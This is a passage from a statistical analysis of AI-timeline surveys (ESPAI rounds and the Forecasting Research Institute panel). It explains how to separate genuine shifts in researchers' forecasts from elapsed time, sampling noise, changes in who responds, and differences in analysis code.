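Fixed-years answers are already probabilities, but their calendar years change with each round. The imaginary researcher who answered both framings in 2023 shows what goes wrong if we compare them directly. A gamma curve with shape 2 and scale 15 passes within two percentage points of all six of her answers. If she takes the survey again in 2028, having learned only that HLMI hasn't arrived, the curve implies these answers:

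| Question | 2023 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 10 years | 14% | 23% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 38% | 47% |
| HLMI within 40 years | 75% | 79% |
| HLMI by 2043 | 38% | 36% |

Her opinion hasn't changed, but her answers to all three of the survey's own questions rise because the questions now cover later years. This makes her look more optimistic, even though her probability for 2043 falls slightly.

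To compare two rounds properly, analysts have to fit a curve to each respondent's answers, read every curve at the same calendar year, and apply the no-arrival formula to the older answers before averaging. For 2050, that means reading the 2016 curves at 34 years and the 2022 curves at 28. A year between the horizons people were asked about works best, because the result then depends little on which family of curves is used.

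Large moves in dates can also look more modest as changes in the probability for a fixed calendar year. In 2022 the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060. A smooth curve through the three points that Adamczewski published for 2023 (20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110) gives roughly 60% by 2060. The 50% year therefore moved 13 years earlier, while the probability of HLMI by 2060 rose by about ten percentage points. A year passing without HLMI would by itself have lowered that probability by about half a point.

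Augenblick and Rabin's main result gives a way to judge whether that is a lot. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the current probability. For a coherent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If she starts at 50%, her uncertainty is 0.25, so her movement should total 0.25 on average by the time she learns the answer. A ten-point change contributes 0.01. She could make 25 such changes before 2060 without exceeding the expected total, so one of them is no sign of overreaction.

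Real forecasters tend to revise their forecasts too much. In a dataset of more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, Augenblick and Rabin found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Random error in reported probabilities also adds movement. Each round of ESPAI has mostly different respondents, so its combined forecast need not change the way one person's belief would.

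No comparable test exists for dates alone. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a coherent person's expected value for some quantity can follow any path if sufficiently extreme outcomes are possible. A coherent forecaster's expected arrival date, like a calendar-year probability, has no predictable drift. But arrival dates have no upper limit, so even wild swings in an expected date wouldn't prove that the forecaster was incoherent.

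## Telling a change of opinion from noise and from changes in the survey

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier. The passing of a year can't explain this, but chance might have brought in more optimistic respondents. The organisers also invited a wider group of people, the mix of questions might have changed, and the analysts revised their code. A shift counts as a change of opinion only if it remains after accounting for all of these.

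### How far chance alone can move a date

With a different few hundred replies in 2022, the combined curve would have reached 50% in a slightly different year. Bootstrapping estimates how different, by treating the respondents as a stand-in for everyone who might have replied:

1. From the 461 people whose 2022 answers about HLMI the analysts used, draw 461 at random, putting each person back after each draw. Some people appear several times and others not at all.
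2. Draw 1,714 people from the 2023 respondents in the same way.
3. Fit and average the curves in each draw, find the two 50% years and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is a 95% interval for the move.

In practice the software needs to fit each person's curve only once, because the curve depends on nobody else's answers.

Requiring that the published bands around two survey rounds' curves not overlap is too strict a test for a change of opinion. Suppose two dates have standard errors (the typical size of a chance error) of 1 and 2 years. Their 95% intervals overlap whenever the dates are less than about 6 years apart. But the standard error of the difference is √(1² + 2²) = 2.2 years, so a gap of 4.4 years is significant at the usual 5% level.

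A worst-case calculation gives a rough upper limit on the noise in ESPAI without resampling. Probabilities lie between 0% and 100%, so their standard deviation can't exceed 50 percentage points, and the standard error of an average of n probabilities can't exceed 50/√n points. Dividing this limit by the slope of the combined curve near its 50% point converts it into years. The slopes for HLMI, read roughly from the published data points, are about 1 percentage point a year in 2023 and two thirds of a point in 2022. For FAOL they are about a fifth of a point in 2023 and a seventh in 2022.

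| | Answers | Largest standard error of the average probability | The same in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2022 | 461 | 2.3 points | 3.5 |
| HLMI, 2023 | 1,714 | 1.2 points | 1.2 |
| FAOL, 2022 | 202 | 3.5 points | 25 |
| FAOL, 2023 | 774 | 1.8 points | 9 |

The worst-case standard error of the difference between the two rounds is about 4 years for HLMI and 27 years for FAOL. The HLMI date moved 13 years, more than three times its standard error, while the FAOL date moved 48 years, less than twice its standard error. Real answers vary less than the worst case, so the evidence for both moves is stronger than these ratios suggest. The FAOL move is still clearly less certain, because it is estimated from fewer answers and a much flatter curve.

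The 2016 round had only 97 answers about FAOL, so the worst case for that round alone is about 30 years. The FAOL date moved by less than that between 2016 and either of the next two rounds.

### Why an ordinary t-test fails

The usual way to compare two groups is a t-test, which divides the difference between their means by its standard error. It is unreliable for answers given in years, as two imaginary survey rounds of ten people show.

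| | Answers, in years | Mean | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 100, 1,000 | 133 | 35.8 |
| Round 2 | 3, 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 50, 1,000,000 | 100,017 | 18.3 |

When the answers in each round are ranked from lowest to highest, nine of the ten in Round 2 are shorter than the answers at the same rank in Round 1. But the mean rose by almost 100,000 years because of one person's answer. The t statistic is about 1 in the direction of longer forecasts, which is far from significant.

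More respondents wouldn't help, because a single enormous answer X among n people adds X/n to the mean and about X/n to the standard error. The ratio of the mean to the standard error therefore stays near 1 however large n is. If four people answer "never" and the analysts enter 100,000,000 years for each, the ratio is about 2. The test then measures how many people said "never", and everyone else's dates hardly affect the result.

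Yuen's test replaces the mean with a trimmed mean, which leaves out a fixed share of the answers at each end, conventionally 20%. In the example that means the two lowest and the two highest. If a round has n answers and the analyst cuts g from each end, h = n − 2g remain. The test statistic is

T = (M₁ − M₂) / √(d₁ + d₂), with d = (n − 1) · s² / (h · (h − 1)) for each round.

M is the trimmed mean, and s² is the variance of the answers after winsorising, which replaces each trimmed answer with the nearest surviving one. For Round 2 the winsorised list is 10, 10, 10, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 30, 30. The variance of the six surviving answers alone would make the trimmed mean look too precise, because chance partly determines which answers survive.

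In the example, d is 118.4 for Round 1 and 24.7 for Round 2, so T = 17.5 / √143.1 = 1.5. Ten people per round are too few to establish a fall of 17.5 years. With a hundred people per round and the same spread of answers, T would be about 5.

Grace and colleagues used a bootstrap version of the test to turn T into a p-value. The analyst shifts both sets of answers so that their trimmed means are equal, resamples from the shifted sets, and calculates T each time. The p-value is the share of resamples in which T is at least as far from zero as the T from the original answers. It estimates how often chance would produce a difference this large if the two groups had the same trimmed mean.

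### What the test found for 2022 and 2023

Grace and colleagues report p = .0001 for the change in HLMI and p = .0052 for FAOL. An appendix table also covers the occupations.

| Milestone | Fall in trimmed mean, in years | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 | 0 |
| FAOL | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 | .0052 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 | .0066 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 | .006 |
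| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 | .0408 |
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 | .908 |
| The respondent's own choice of a last job | 31.7 | 4.5 to 59.0 | .0264 |

The appendix gives p = 0 for HLMI, while the main text gives .0001. Every p-value in the table is a multiple of .0002, as 5,000 resamples would produce. If there were 5,000 resamples, none matched the real T, and we can conclude only that p is below about .0002. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

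Whether the test compared horizons or dates matters more, and the paper doesn't state this directly. Respondents in this framing typed a number of years, and the cleaning rules convert any calendar year to years from the survey, so the figures must be horizons. The rounds were about 14 months apart, so a researcher who kept the same date in mind would have given a horizon 14 months shorter. Subtracting 14 months is the strictest correction for elapsed time.

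After the correction, the HLMI forecast still falls by 11.3 years, with an interval of 6.4 to 16.2. The corrected intervals for FAOL and AI researcher also exclude zero by a wide margin. The intervals for surgeons and retail salespeople include zero, so elapsed time could account for what looked like a significant change.

Unlike the published dates, the test uses only the fixed-probabilities framing and compares trimmed means of individual answers instead of averaged curves, so the two can disagree. For truck drivers, the published 50% year moved earlier, but the trimmed mean horizon in the table rose slightly, which implies a later date.

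An ordinary t-test would work for the other half of the sample, who gave probabilities instead of years. The analyst could apply it to the average probability of HLMI by, say, 2050, after correcting the 2022 curves for elapsed time.

### The 32 repeated tasks

For the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, Grace and colleagues report that the 50% year moved 1.0 year earlier on average, with a standard deviation of 2.0 and a standard error of 0.18. But the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.0/√32 = 0.35, and 0.18 would require about 120 independent tasks.

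The paper doesn't explain why the printed figure is half the expected one. It might be a slip, or it might measure a different kind of uncertainty. The formula with √32 estimates how much the average would vary if another 32 tasks had been chosen. Resampling respondents estimates how much it would vary if other people had answered about the same 32. If the tasks were independent, the intervals in the appendix table imply that this second kind of standard error is about 0.28 for the fixed-probabilities half of the respondents. Adding the other half would reduce it to about 0.2, close to the printed figure.

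The forecasts for different tasks aren't independent, because each respondent in 2023 answered about four of them. Someone who expects slow progress tends to give late dates for all four, so a sample with unusually many such people would make the forecasts later for many tasks at once. If a person's answers to different tasks have a correlation of 0.5, having four answers per person multiplies the variance of the overall average by 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 compared with independent answers, which raises a standard error of 0.18 to 0.28. Bootstrapping accounts for this if it resamples respondents, with all their answers, instead of single answers.

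With the larger standard error of 0.35, the average move of one year is still 2.8 standard errors from zero. The number of tasks that moved in each direction is weaker evidence. Dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. If each task were equally likely to move either way, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 11% of the time, and more often when tasks share respondents.

Testing the tasks one at a time also risks false positives. When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in twenty, so we would expect 1.6 from 32 tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 81%.

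In the appendix table, seven of the 32 tasks have p-values below .05. If the tests were independent, seven false positives would occur only about once in a thousand times, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole group. But the table doesn't show which of the seven are real. The simplest safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives .05/32 = .0016, and no task passes. The closest is writing a bestselling novel or story, at .0038. It is also the only one of the seven whose interval stays above zero after a correction for the 14 months between the rounds.

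The forecasts for the tasks as a group therefore probably moved somewhat earlier. This table is not strong enough evidence for a claim about a single task, such as that researchers now expect robots to win a city race sooner.

### A different group of people

A significance test can rule out sampling noise, but the organisers also changed the population they sampled, inviting authors from two venues in 2022 and from six in 2023. If authors at the four new venues expected earlier dates, the average would have moved earlier even if nobody had changed their mind.

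Grace and colleagues checked this within the 2023 data, where 58% of participants had published at one of the two original venues. The 50% year for HLMI differed by 0.25 years between the old and new groups, and most tasks differed by less than six months. The largest differences were 6.3 years for FAOL and 4.5 years for beating professional testers at every Atari game. Even if the full 6.3 years had carried over into the combined date, it would account for about an eighth of the 48-year move in FAOL.

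The more direct check is to recompute the 2023 dates using only responses from the original two venues. The samples would still differ in one way, because a conference's authors change from year to year.

Where respondents studied matters more to their forecasts than where they publish. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. In 2023, the Asian-educated group's date was 11 years earlier than that of all other respondents combined.

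A change in the mix of respondents can move the date on its own. Suppose only the proportions of two groups change between survey rounds. In both rounds, the Asian-educated group reaches an average probability of 50% after 18 years and everyone else after 29 years, and both averages rise by one percentage point a year around that time.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian-educated respondents | 30% | 60% |
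| Their probability of HLMI within 24 years | 56% | 56% |
| Everyone else's probability | 45% | 45% |
| Combined probability within 24 years | 48.3% | 51.6% |
| Combined 50% point | 25.7 years | 22.4 years |

The forecast moves 3.3 years closer even though neither group's opinions have changed. To correct for the changed mix of respondents, the analyst gives each Asian-educated respondent in Round 2 a weight of 30/60 = 0.5 and everyone else a weight of 70/40 = 1.75. This returns the average to 48.3% and the 50% point to 25.7 years.

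Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because it gives a few people much more weight. In the example, 100 weighted replies are about as informative as 73 unweighted ones. Reweighting also corrects only for characteristics that the organisers recorded.

In the real survey, the mix of regions can't explain the 13-year move in HLMI. Asian-educated respondents gave dates 11 years earlier than the others, so even going from no Asian-educated respondents to only Asian-educated respondents would bring the date forward by just 11 years. A change in the mix could more easily explain a smaller move, since a rise of 20 percentage points in the Asian-educated share would bring the date forward by about two years.

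### People who don't reply

Between 83% and 90% of the people invited in the last three rounds didn't answer, and their opinions may differ from those of the people who did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of this kind may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee.

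Most of these characteristics showed no significant link to the HLMI date. At least for seniority, this is weaker evidence against a link than it seems, because the analysts compared four citation groups of only 53 to 63 people each. A comparison that small could easily have missed a real difference of ten years.

Region is the clearest case in which both opinions and response rates differ. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology, people who studied in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee. They also gave earlier dates for HLMI, so the published date is probably a little too late. Asian-educated people made up about 39% of the respondents whose region the analysts knew, which suggests they were about 46% of the people invited (39/0.84). Correcting for this seven-point gap would make the date about ten months earlier.

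People may also decline to respond because of their opinions, which public records don't reveal. The invitation was vague, but it linked to earlier rounds and named some of the organisers. AI Impacts cites a tiny informal poll in which such reasons might account for about 10% of non-respondents, but doubts that the true figure is that high. Only 7.6% of those who replied in 2023 had thought a great deal about when HLMI might arrive, so enthusiasts for the subject didn't dominate the sample.

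A bias that stays the same between rounds has little effect on comparisons between them. If non-respondents would give dates g years later than respondents, and the response rate is r, the published date is too early by roughly (1 − r) · g. With a gap of ten years, the error would be 8.3 years at the 2022 response rate of 17% and 8.5 years at the 2023 rate of 15%, so the difference between the two dates would be off by only 0.2 years. At the 2024 rate of 10%, the error would be 9 years, only half a year more than in 2023.

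The gap would have had to change by about 15 years between the two rounds to produce a false 13-year move. ChatGPT launched in that period and might have changed who chose to answer a survey about AI, but an effect of that size is hard to believe without some other sign of it. One possible sign would be many more people giving up partway, but the share of respondents who finished the questionnaire rose from 73% in 2022 to 95% in 2023. About 62% of respondents gave a usable answer about HLMI each year.

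Portfolio reports that the 2024 round probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. Higher payments or more reminders can't fix this, since the organisers only invite people who publish there. Reweighting can't correct for a group that is absent from the sample either. If company researchers expect earlier dates than academics do, their gradual disappearance from the sample would push the survey's date later and hide part of any shift towards earlier dates.

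Asking the same people again would remove these differences in composition, except those caused by dropout. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues had only 49 repeat respondents, so its result was noisy, but even a few hundred in each ESPAI round would be a valuable check on the main sample.

### The same question, or a similar one

ESPAI's organisers have kept the questions almost identical since 2016. According to AI Impacts, they have only added a few questions and made minor edits to task descriptions to keep them accurate. Changes in the definitions of HLMI and FAOL therefore can't explain a shift in forecasts between rounds.

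Forecasts for a task that may already be feasible can drift even when the wording stays the same. The organisers kept every task from 2016, including any they might consider done. Respondents can't give a negative number of years, so a person who regards a task as trivial will type something like one year in each survey. Her forecast date then moves a year later for each year between surveys, even though her opinion hasn't changed.

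The mix of framings also needs checking, because respondents given fixed years expect HLMI much later than those given fixed probabilities. The cleaning rules can upset the even split between the framings by removing answers with falling probabilities, which people who misread the fixed-years question are likely to give. In 2023 the final numbers for HLMI were 875 for fixed probabilities and 837 for fixed years, which is close enough to even. A 60 to 40 split in favor of fixed probabilities would have moved the combined date about two years earlier.

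An analyst can avoid the problem by comparing each framing only with the same framing in other rounds, or by giving the two framings equal weight in every round. For HLMI, Grace and colleagues point out that respondents given fixed years in 2023, the framing that leads to later dates, placed the 50% point 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined forecast first published for 2022. The forecast would therefore have moved earlier even if every respondent in 2023 had received that framing.

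The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues changed the definition. Its main question set an easier standard than HLMI, so its forecasts can't be compared directly with those from the ESPAI rounds of 2016 and 2022, even though it sampled researchers who had published at the same two conferences. Of the 2,652 researchers surveyed, 524 replied.

An easier standard should give an earlier date, yet the 2019 date was slightly later than the reanalysed 2016 one, which suggests that researchers had become more doubtful. We can't tell how much more doubtful from the two dates alone, because we don't know how many years earlier the easier standard makes the forecast. Giving each definition to a random half of the new sample would have measured that difference.

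### Running every round through the same code

Some of the movement between published dates comes from changes in the analysis. In a footnote to their preprint, Grace and colleagues say the 2022 survey's date for HLMI changed from 2059 to 2060 because of small alterations in the code and better data cleaning. Both figures remain in circulation, and Portfolio still used 2059 in 2026. The HLMI date moved by 12 or 13 years in the next survey round, depending on which figure is used for 2022.

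The paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds gives the 2016 survey's forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) as 2136 in the main text and 2138 in an appendix table. Adding 122 years to 2016 gives 2138, and adding a rounded 120 years gives 2136, so rounding may explain the whole difference.

Larger differences appear when other people process the same answers. Zhang and colleagues' reanalysis put the 2016 survey's date for HLMI at 2058 instead of 2061, and Adamczewski's rerun put the 2023 survey's date for FAOL at 2110 instead of 2116.

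Differences of this size hardly affect a 13-year move in HLMI or a 48-year move in FAOL. But they are larger than the one-year move in HLMI between 2016 and 2022, so its size and even its direction could depend on who processed the data.

The remedy is to run the raw answers from all rounds through one version of the code, with the same rules for cleaning the data, treating answers of "never", and fitting and combining curves. Any quirk in the method then affects every round, so most of its effect cancels when the rounds are compared. An analyst who improves the code should rerun the old rounds and publish both results, as Grace and colleagues did when they revised the 2022 date. Readers can then see that the change from 2059 to 2060 came from processing and that the change from 2060 to 2047 still needs explaining.

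The shift can also be checked by comparing the raw answers, without fitted curves. Grace and colleagues report that in the 2016 round the median answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 100 years, or 2116. In 2023 the median answer in the fixed-probabilities framing was 70 years, or 2093. The raw median therefore moved 23 years earlier, almost the same as the 22 years between the published dates of 2138 and 2116. Processing is unlikely to have created this shift, but chance might have, because there were so few answers in 2016.

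Rerunning everything is now much easier because Adamczewski's code is open for anyone to use, as AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced. Adamczewski wrote that AI Impacts planned to analyse future rounds with it. If the older dates are not recalculated too, a change of software could look like a change of opinion. The published date for FAOL fell 18 years, from 2116 in 2023 to 2098 in 2024. If the 2024 date comes from the new code, the matching figure for 2023 is 2110, and the change of software accounts for six of those 18 years.

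## How the forecasts moved from 2016 to 2026

Over the four rounds of ESPAI, the 50% year moved 19 years earlier for HLMI and 40 years earlier for FAOL. Most of the HLMI change came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Grace and colleagues published the figures for the first three rounds, and those for the last come from Portfolio. The numbers in parentheses are years after the survey.

| Round | Respondents | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% |
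|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 (9) | 2061 (45) | 2036 (20) | 2138 (122) |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 (7) | 2060 (38) | – | 2164 (142) |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 (4) | 2047 (24) | 2037 (14) | 2116 (93) |
| 2024 | 1,580 | – | 2042 (18) | – | 2098 (74) |

Portfolio gives no 10% years for 2024, and the table also has no 10% year for FAOL in 2022. The FAOL dates are based on answers from 97 people in 2016, 202 in 2022 and 774 in 2023, far fewer than the numbers in the second column.

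Portfolio sums up the series by noting that the horizon for HLMI shrank from 45 years to 18 in eight years. The horizon would have shrunk by eight years even if the forecast date had stayed at 2061. Someone who held the 2016 forecast and learned only that HLMI hadn't arrived by 2024 would have put the date between 2061 and about 2066. The 2024 forecast was 2042, so changes in opinion account for a shift of 19 to about 24 years.

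### From 2016 to 2022

The questions and the pool of people hardly changed in this period, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

After the correction for elapsed time, the 10% year for HLMI had hardly moved and the 50% year was only one to five years earlier. Sampling noise could easily produce a difference of that size, since the worst-case standard error for the 2022 date alone is 3.5 years. These results are therefore not good evidence that researchers changed their minds about HLMI.

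The FAOL forecast moved 26 years later. About five of those years are elapsed time, and the worst-case standard error for the other 21 is nearly 40 years. The data therefore can't support the conclusion that, by 2022, researchers had become less confident about automating jobs while their views on tasks held steady.

### From 2022 to 2023

AI Impacts said that the expected time to human-level performance dropped by one to five decades in the next round. The low end is the 13-year drop for HLMI, and the high end is the 48-year drop for FAOL.

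The shift in HLMI forecasts is the best-established change in the series. Sampling noise cannot account for it, and neither can elapsed time, the wider range of venues or the mix of framings.

The FAOL forecast probably moved as well, but it is unclear by how much. The 95% interval for the fall in the trimmed mean runs from 13 to 62 years, so "five decades" sounds too precise for a change that might have been less than two decades.

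The launch of ChatGPT between the two surveys is the obvious explanation, but dates alone can't show what moved them.

### The December 2024 round

The organisers collected the most recent answers in December 2024 and published them 21 months later, in September 2026. The respondents had seen none of the models released in 2025 and 2026, so their forecasts shouldn't be quoted as what researchers think now.

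AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but that can't be right, since the organisation's own list gives 2,778 respondents for 2023. The smaller sample matters for judging whether the five-year move in the HLMI forecast is real. Neither AI Impacts' notice nor Portfolio reports a significance test, but a rough one is possible.

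If the same shares of respondents gave usable answers as in the two previous rounds (about 62% for HLMI and 28% for FAOL), the 2024 dates are based on roughly 980 and 440 answers. With the slopes of the 2023 curves, the worst-case standard errors are:

| | Move since 2023 | Standard error of the move | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5 years | 2 years | 2.5 |
| FAOL, as published | 18 years | 15 years | 1.2 |
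| FAOL, if the new code produced the 2024 date | 12 years | 15 years | 0.8 |

The change in the HLMI forecast is therefore larger than chance would normally produce. A change of software doesn't explain it, because Adamczewski's code also gives 2047 for the 2023 survey. The regional mix could explain it only if the share of respondents educated in Asia rose by about 45 percentage points.

Almost a quarter of the 2024 replies came from people invited by mistake and were removed. The effect of removing them is harder to assess. If the 2023 sample contained the same proportion of such people and nobody removed them, they would have had to give dates about 22 years later than everyone else to account for a five-year move in the forecast, which seems unlikely.

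Researchers probably moved their HLMI forecasts somewhat earlier during 2024, but by much less than in the previous step. Their FAOL forecasts moved in the same direction, but that change could easily be noise.

Another result from the round shows how a median can exaggerate a change. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps to 10% once half of them answer 10% or more. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, depending on the wording. In 2024 the share was 51% across three wordings combined, so the median could have doubled because a few people in every hundred changed their answer.

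### Why single tasks moved so little

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecasts for the 32 repeated tasks moved only one year earlier on average. It seems odd that these forecasts changed so little when the forecast for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier.

Much of the contrast comes from how far away the forecast dates were. The horizon for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24 (37%), and the horizon for FAOL fell from 142 years to 93 (35%). A similar percentage cut would shorten a task's horizon from six years in the summer of 2022 to slightly less than four in October 2023, moving its date earlier by just under a year.

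Many of the tasks are about that close. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 respondents gave AI at least an even chance of being able to do each of two tasks by 2028, building a payment-processing website from scratch and writing a song that passes for a popular musician's. Dates this close can't move 13 years earlier, because they would fall in the past.

The contrast shrinks further when we express the moves as changes in probability. A task six years away, with a spread of opinion similar in proportion to its horizon, would have a probability curve that rises about four percentage points a year, much more steeply than the curves for HLMI and FAOL.

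| | Move in the 50% year | Slope of the 2022 curve, per year | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task six years away | 1 year | about 4 points | 4 points |
| HLMI | 13 years | 0.67 points | 9 points |
| FAOL | 48 years | 0.14 points | 7 points |

The first row is illustrative, since the real tasks have different horizons. But on this measure, the FAOL forecast moved less than the HLMI forecast, and the task forecasts moved perhaps half as much as either.

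The same pattern appears within a single milestone. Between 2022 and 2023, the 10% year for HLMI moved two years earlier, while the 50% year moved 13 years earlier. For FAOL, the raw answers can be compared with those from 2016. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent in 2016 put the 10%, 50% and 90% points 50, 100 and 200 years away. In 2023, the medians in the fixed-probabilities framing were 40, 70 and 100 years. In calendar years, the 10% point moved 3 years earlier, the 50% point 23 and the 90% point 93. Few people answered in 2016, so the exact figures are shaky, but the 90% point clearly moved most.

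Forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) can shift more than forecasts for individual tasks. The difference may be more than an arithmetic effect, because both milestones depend on the tasks that are hardest to automate. Someone who used to expect a few kinds of work to remain unautomated for two centuries, and now expects one century, will move her HLMI and FAOL dates much earlier without changing her date for folding laundry.

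Elapsed time also affects the dates for near tasks more visibly. Suppose a respondent in 2016 expected a task to become feasible in 2024, with a gamma curve of shape 2. If it still isn't feasible after seven years, her date moves to 2028 even though her opinion hasn't changed. If she has also become more optimistic and cuts the remaining five years by 35%, her new date is early 2026, which is still later than her original one. A list of tasks whose dates have moved later since 2016 is therefore poor evidence that researchers have grown more pessimistic about them.

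### Asking the same people again

ESPAI surveys mostly new people each time, so its analysts have to argue that the new sample resembles the old one. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, known as LEAP, surveys the same people repeatedly, which allows a direct comparison of their forecasts over time.

Suppose a panel has 100 members. Forty are sceptics who give some milestone a 20% chance by 2040, and the other 60 give it 50%, so the average is 38%. A year later, half the sceptics have left and nobody has changed their mind, but the average has risen to 42.5%. Comparing the 80 remaining members with their own earlier answers gives 42.5% both times, so it shows no change.

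Asking the same people twice also measures change more precisely. If answers have a variance of σ² in each round, the average change has a variance of 2σ²/n with two separate samples of n people and 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n with the same n people, where ρ is the correlation between their old and new answers. With a correlation of 0.8, asking 264 people twice is as precise as asking two separate samples of 1,320 people each.

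The panel's first real test came in the wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from its opening wave, nine months earlier, for the first time. A total of 264 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) answered it both times. The results are in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

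Panelists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Each panelist's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by the probabilities they assigned.

| | First wave | Spring 2026 | Change |
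|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Because the question names a fixed year, it needs no correction of the kind that a 50% year does.

The institute's post gives no margin of error, but it reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. If individual changes follow a bell curve, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.9, and the average change among 100 people would have a standard error of 0.09. On those assumptions, the experts' rise is a little over two standard errors and probably real. The superforecasters' rise is more likely to be real, unless very few of them answered twice.

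Another 15% of participants moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one. Successive ESPAI rounds can show only how the average changed, not these individual moves in opposite directions.

The matched comparison covers only the experts who stayed, so dropout limits what it can establish. The first three waves had 339 experts, so at least 75 of them, or 22%, are missing from the 264 in the comparison. If exactly 22% were missing, their answers would have had to fall by an average of 0.7 of a level to cancel the rise of 0.20 among those who stayed. If half were missing, an average fall of 0.20 would be enough. The post doesn't report how many experts left or how their first answers compared with those of the experts who stayed, though that comparison would be easy to publish.

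Staying on a panel may also change how people answer. Someone who answers questions about AI every month probably follows the news more closely than a colleague who doesn't, which would tend to make her forecasts change more. She may also remember her last answer and be reluctant to depart from it, which would make them change less. Asking a new sample the same question at the same time as the panel would help to measure these effects.

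### What the panel expected in spring 2026

In the same wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A footnote in the post gives a different standard, "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, but respondents appear to have read the longer definition instead.

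Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%. They then gave dates on the assumption that this happens:

| | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AGI arrives before 2100 | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |

The superforecasters' median was 2047, with the same 80% chance of arrival.

The year 2050 is the 50% point on a curve that assumes AGI arrives this century. With an 80% chance of arrival, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40%, so 2050 is not the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional curve reaches 50/80, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the last two points in the table, at about 2057. This is approximate, because the median answers to the two parts needn't come from the same person. The two-part question solves a problem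 with ESPAI's gamma curves by letting respondents put some probability on AGI not arriving this century.

The gap between ESPAI's 2042 for HLMI and the panel's 2050 or 2057 for AGI can't show that experts became more cautious after December 2024. The panel's definition of AGI leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost, both of which should make it come sooner than HLMI, but it also requires a majority of panelists to agree that AGI has arrived. The forecasts also come from different groups of respondents and were processed differently.

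The panel also forecast a nearer milestone on a benchmark run by METR, an AI evaluation organisation. The benchmark rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert. The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037.

Response dates are a small source of drift in these answers. When the wave opened, the record at that success rate was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the wave closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Panelists who answered in the last few days could take into account a doubling that the others hadn't seen, so analysts comparing this wave with a later one should check when each person replied.

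The matched answers show that panelists now expect AI to have a larger impact by 2040. It is not yet clear whether they have moved their dates for AGI, because the institute has not published a second set of answers to the AGI question.

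## Checking the forecasts against what happened

When researchers move a forecast date, the new date may not be more accurate. The only direct check is to compare forecasts with events. This isn't possible yet for HLMI or FAOL, but many of the forecast dates for individual tasks have passed.

### How to score a task forecast

Scoring a set of task forecasts takes three steps:

1. Choose a date and decide which tasks were feasible by then.
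2. Read the probability of each task for that date off its combined curve.
3. Compute the Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome.

For n tasks with forecast probabilities pᵢ, the score is

B = (1/n) · Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

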